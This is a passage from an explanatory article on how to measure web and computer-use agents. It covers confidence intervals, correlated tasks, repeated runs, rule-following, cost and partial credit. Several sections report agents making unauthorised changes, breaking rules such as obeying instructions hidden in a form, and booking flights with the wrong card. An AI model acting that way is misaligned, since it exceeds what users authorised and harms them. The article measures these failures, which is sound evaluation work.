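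The formula fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an agent completes all 300 tasks, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas an exact calculation puts the lower end at 98.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks where their results differ help show which agent is better. Suppose they differ on six tasks and agent A wins all six. If the agents were equally good, each would have an equal chance of winning each of these tasks, and the probability that one agent would win all six would be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 3.1%. With five tasks it would be 6.3%, above the usual 5% threshold. A statistically significant lead therefore requires a difference of at least six tasks, which is 2 percentage points on a 300-task benchmark but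 18 on a 33-task benchmark.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied this test to old results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Princeton's collection of agent tests. The results covered 32 runs on 33 tasks from AssistantBench, the set of time-consuming web searches. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no two runs that differed by more than chance could explain. Some of the agents may well be better than others, but 33 tasks are too few to show it.

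The leaders on WebArena-Verified are also hard to rank. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* puts NorthCUA-Pro 2.3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. If the two scores came from separate samples of 812 tasks, the margin of error on that lead would be 4.3 points. Comparing the two agents task by task would reduce the margin to about 3.1 points if their results had a correlation of 0.5, so the lead could still be due to chance.

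### Related tasks count for less

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. An agent that can't find one customer's last order will probably fail to find another's. Survey statisticians adjust for such groups with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

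Here $m$ is the average number of tasks per template, about 3.4 for WebArena, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on tasks that share a template. $\rho$ is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference and 1 if the tasks always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of tasks by $D$ gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative, and the margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$.

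| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | Margin of error for a score of 73.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 812 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 551 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 372 | ±4.5 points |
| 1 | 3.37 | 241 | ±5.5 points |

*Calculations for WebArena's 812 tasks and 241 templates.*

In WebArena, the correlation between results on tasks from the same template must be well below 1, because GPT-4 completed every task in only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined. Repeated attempts at the same task offer another rough guide. Their correlation was 0.48 in a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and reasoning. Two different tasks from one template are presumably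 less alike than two attempts at one task, so 0.2 to 0.5 is a reasonable guess for WebArena.

Accounting for shared templates can change a conclusion. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a small data-analysis agent beat a larger model by 23.7 points on 80 tasks, a lead that appeared too large to be due to chance. But the tasks came from only ten templates, and when the researchers resampled templates instead of tasks, the confidence interval ran from −12.5 to +56.2 points, which includes zero. Ten templates are also too few for a trustworthy interval. *WebArena Verified* addresses the problem by averaging success rates over templates and reporting confidence intervals.

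### Once in three tries, or every time

An agent may complete a task today and fail it tomorrow, because language models choose their words partly at random and web pages sometimes load slowly or not at all. If $p_x$ is the agent's chance of completing task $x$ on any one attempt, two measures describe what happens over $k$ independent attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average of } 1-(1-p_x)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \text{average of } p_x^k$$

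Running an agent several times on each task gives two measures: the share of tasks it completes at least once and the share it completes every time.

Two agents can both have a success rate of 60% but differ in how consistently they complete each task. Agent A has a 60% chance on every task. In three attempts at each task, it completes 93.6% of tasks at least once but only 21.6% every time. Agent B always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so both measures are 60%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that an average success rate does not show how the chance of success varies between tasks.

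Agent A is more useful when the user can easily recognise a good result and discard the others, as in a product search. Agent B is better for placing orders, where a failed attempt may leave a wrong order behind, because the user can learn which tasks to give it.

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran web agents three times on four of WebArena's sites. These are the results for a plain agent on the shop's 187 tasks:

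| Model | Average of three runs (%) | At least one success (%) | Three successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8 | 54.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 46.0 | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5 | 46.5 | 27.8 |

All three models are much more like agent B than agent A. If Gemini had the same chance of success on every task, it would have completed only 11% of them in all three runs. Even so, its result changed between runs on 22 tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's changed on 35.

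An overall success rate can stay steady across runs while individual results change. On the live websites in *PersonaTrail* (2026), the two models that were run three times had scores with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. But small differences between agents can reverse. Hajimiri and colleagues found that a plain agent could beat a more elaborate one in one run and lose to it in the next.

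Computer-use agents often fail at tasks they complete on other attempts. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave an agent with GPT-5 ten attempts at each task in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% on all ten attempts.

Random word choice caused only part of the inconsistency. Removing it made two smaller models more consistent and a third less consistent. Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the evaluator would check, the share that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. So some of the inconsistency came from vague tasks, which the agent interpreted differently each time.

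Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but only up to a point. In an example from Miller where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, attempting every task twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of tasks. Small improvements also take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on a 500-task programming benchmark takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

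Repeated runs under good conditions also don't show how an agent performs when conditions are poor. In *WAREX* (2025), simulated network errors reduced the success rate on WebArena from 12.4% to 3.7%.

### Finishing the task but breaking a rule

An office might require an agent to ask for confirmation before deleting a customer's record. An agent that deletes the right record without asking completes the task but breaks the rule.

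Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, built a test for such cases with 375 tasks in GitLab, WebArena's store-management site and a customer-records system. The tasks carry 3,057 rules in total, including rules against opening restricted pages, inventing missing details and obeying instructions hidden in a form. If $C_t$ is 1 when the agent completes task $t$ and $V_t$ is the number of violations, then over $T$ tasks

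$$\text{completion under policy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[V_t = 0]$$

so a completed task counts only if the agent broke no rules.

| Agent | Completed (%) | Completed under policy (%) | Share of completions that followed every rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34 | 20 | 59 |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26 | 15 | 58 |
| WebVoyager | 12.8 | 10.3 | 80 |
| Average | 24.3 | 15.0 | 62 |

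*From Levy and colleagues. The last column is a calculation.*

WebVoyager appears to follow the rules best, but Levy and colleagues think it got stuck before most of them applied. As the number of rules per task rose from one to five or more, completion barely changed, but completion under policy fell from 18.2% to 7.1%. Some decline was inevitable because each added rule is another one that an agent can break.

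All three agents used GPT-4o, so the figures are out of date. The scoring was also lenient, because a task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. The agents succeeded and followed the rules in all three attempts on 2% to 5% of the tasks.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tests 11 newer models on tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, which they handle through direct commands instead of web pages. A program compares every change a model makes with a list of the changes the user authorised. The models met the goal in 89.2% of attempts, but 12.8% of those attempts also included an unauthorised change.

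The 12.8% figure includes tasks with ambiguous requests, which make up 45 of the 201. In one, the agent is told to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two, and it should ask which one. These tasks have no goal to check, so every attempt counts as successful. On the remaining tasks, 4.1% of successful attempts included an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does its job but also causes a side effect.

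Models with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they make unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often, at 87.6% and 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

### What does a success cost?

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* records each agent's cost as well as its success rate. Its 2025 results for Online-Mind2Web show that ranking agents by cost can give a very different order from ranking them by success rate.

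| Model and scaffold | Success rate (%) | Cost of 300 tasks | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SeeAct | 42.3 | $171 | $1.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use | 40.0 | $1,577 | $13.14 |
| o3, SeeAct | 39.0 | $259 | $2.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Browser-Use | 29.0 | $9 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SeeAct | 26.7 | $5 | $0.06 |

*From Princeton's leaderboard. The last column is a calculation.*

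Claude had the second-highest success rate but cost the most, nine times as much as GPT-5. Gemini's cost per success was less than a tenth that of any of the top three. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no cheaper agent does at least as well. In this table, GPT-5 and both Gemini agents are on the frontier, and Claude and o3 are not. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks.

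The dollar amounts are less reliable than the success rates. In October 2026, the leaderboard's maintainers announced that they had counted some models' usage twice, which doubled the listed costs, and they have not yet corrected the table. The listed costs also leave out the discounts that providers give for repeated text. Srinivasan and Menzies found a programming run listed at $489 that should have been about $42. Correcting the double counting alone would not make Claude cheaper than GPT-5 here, but the true cost ratio could be far from nine. Prices also change, as when o3's fell by 80% after its release.

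Cost also limits which models get tested. The leaderboard's researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because they expected the test to cost about $20,000.

More recent tests compare agents by the number of tokens they use, which doesn't depend on prices. Hajimiri and colleagues gave a plain agent 15 steps per task on WebArena and compared it with agents that had 10 steps and an added memory or set of skills. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent had the highest success rate, 44.8%, and used the fewest tokens. With GPT-5.4-mini, it again had the highest success rate, 32.7%, but ReasoningBank, an agent with a memory of earlier attempts, used 10% fewer tokens and completed 24.6% of the tasks. If a failed task does little harm, the agent that uses fewer tokens might still be the better choice.

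A success rate doesn't show how long an agent took. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard doesn't report time, because running hundreds of tests at once causes delays that an ordinary user wouldn't see. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) records both success and reaction time on tasks where an agent has to wait for something, such as a new job advert that mentions a certain skill. It records reaction time because an agent can count as successful even if it reports a share price long after the price reached the target.

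GPT-5.4's cost and success rate depended heavily on its tools for waiting. On 40-minute tasks, it cost $4.65 and completed 56% of the tasks when it could only pause for a fixed time and then check the page again. With a tool that woke it when the page changed, it cost $0.48 and completed 69%.

### A wrong answer and a wrong purchase

A success rate scores every failure as zero. As the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* points out, an agent that declines to answer gets the same score as one that leaks the user's credit card details. Some agents in its tests booked flights with the wrong card.

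Equal scoring also encourages guessing. Suppose instead that a success earns 1 point, doing nothing earns 0 and a harmful mistake loses $L$ points. An agent with a chance $p$ of success should then act only if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong purchase costs four times what a right one is worth, the agent should buy only when it is more than 80% sure. A plain success rate doesn't penalize wrong purchases ($L = 0$), so any attempt is worth making.

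*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes two safety measures, the share of tasks without a violation and the average severity of violations. A minor violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. If one agent commits ten minor violations in 100 tasks and another commits four serious ones in the same number of tasks, the second has fewer violations but a higher total weight, 4 compared with 2.5.

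A test may miss an agent's worst failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 tasks, a 300-task benchmark has a 74% chance of missing it, and weighting failures by severity can't correct for a failure that didn't occur during the test.

Tasks can have weights too. Suppose a benchmark has 80 questions and 20 purchases. Agent A gets 70 questions and 8 purchases right, for a success rate of 78%. Agent B gets 58 questions and 18 purchases right, for 76%. If a purchase has more than 1.2 times the weight of a question, B scores higher. Most shoppers would probably set the weight much higher, but a developer who already knew the results could pick a weight to suit either agent.

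### Partial credit or one strict number?

Partial credit, like WebShop's graded reward, separates an agent that nearly finished a task from one that never started. The gap between partial credit and full success can be large. On the personal-computer tasks in *MyPCBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 met 81.8% of the weighted criteria but completed only 55.4% of the tasks perfectly. Microsoft's small web agent in *Fara-1.5* (2026) scored 64.5% for its process and 32.3% for its outcomes.

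This extra detail is more useful to a developer than to a customer, since an order with the right product and the wrong address isn't half as useful to the customer as a correct one. The two scores can also move in opposite directions, as on WebShop. In one comparison in *CUAWright* (2026), a new way of running an agent on desktop tasks raised the agent's partial score by 4.6 points, lowered its strict success rate by 2.6 points and saved $8.60 per task. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user needs.

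The best argument for a strict success rate is that it requires fewer choices. Anyone can understand that an agent completed 180 of 300 tasks. A weighted score requires many decisions, such as how many points a correct address is worth, and a reader can't easily tell whether the developer made them before or after seeing the results. Scores from papers that use different weights also can't be compared.

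Developers can still adjust a strict rate by leaving out tasks or repeating failed runs. Some "strict" rates are also based on a partial score. *ClawsBench*, for example, counts an attempt as a success if it earns at least 0.8 out of 1. But these choices are few enough to state in a sentence or two.

The most sensible arrangement is to keep the strict success rate as the main result and report harm and cost separately beside it. *ClawsBench* does this for safety by scoring unsafe actions separately from ordinary success. A developer can add a weighted score for a particular use, such as shopping, if the weights are published before the test. But a rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* had committed beforehand to treating its tasks as independent, and it reported the original interval alongside the wider one that undermined it.
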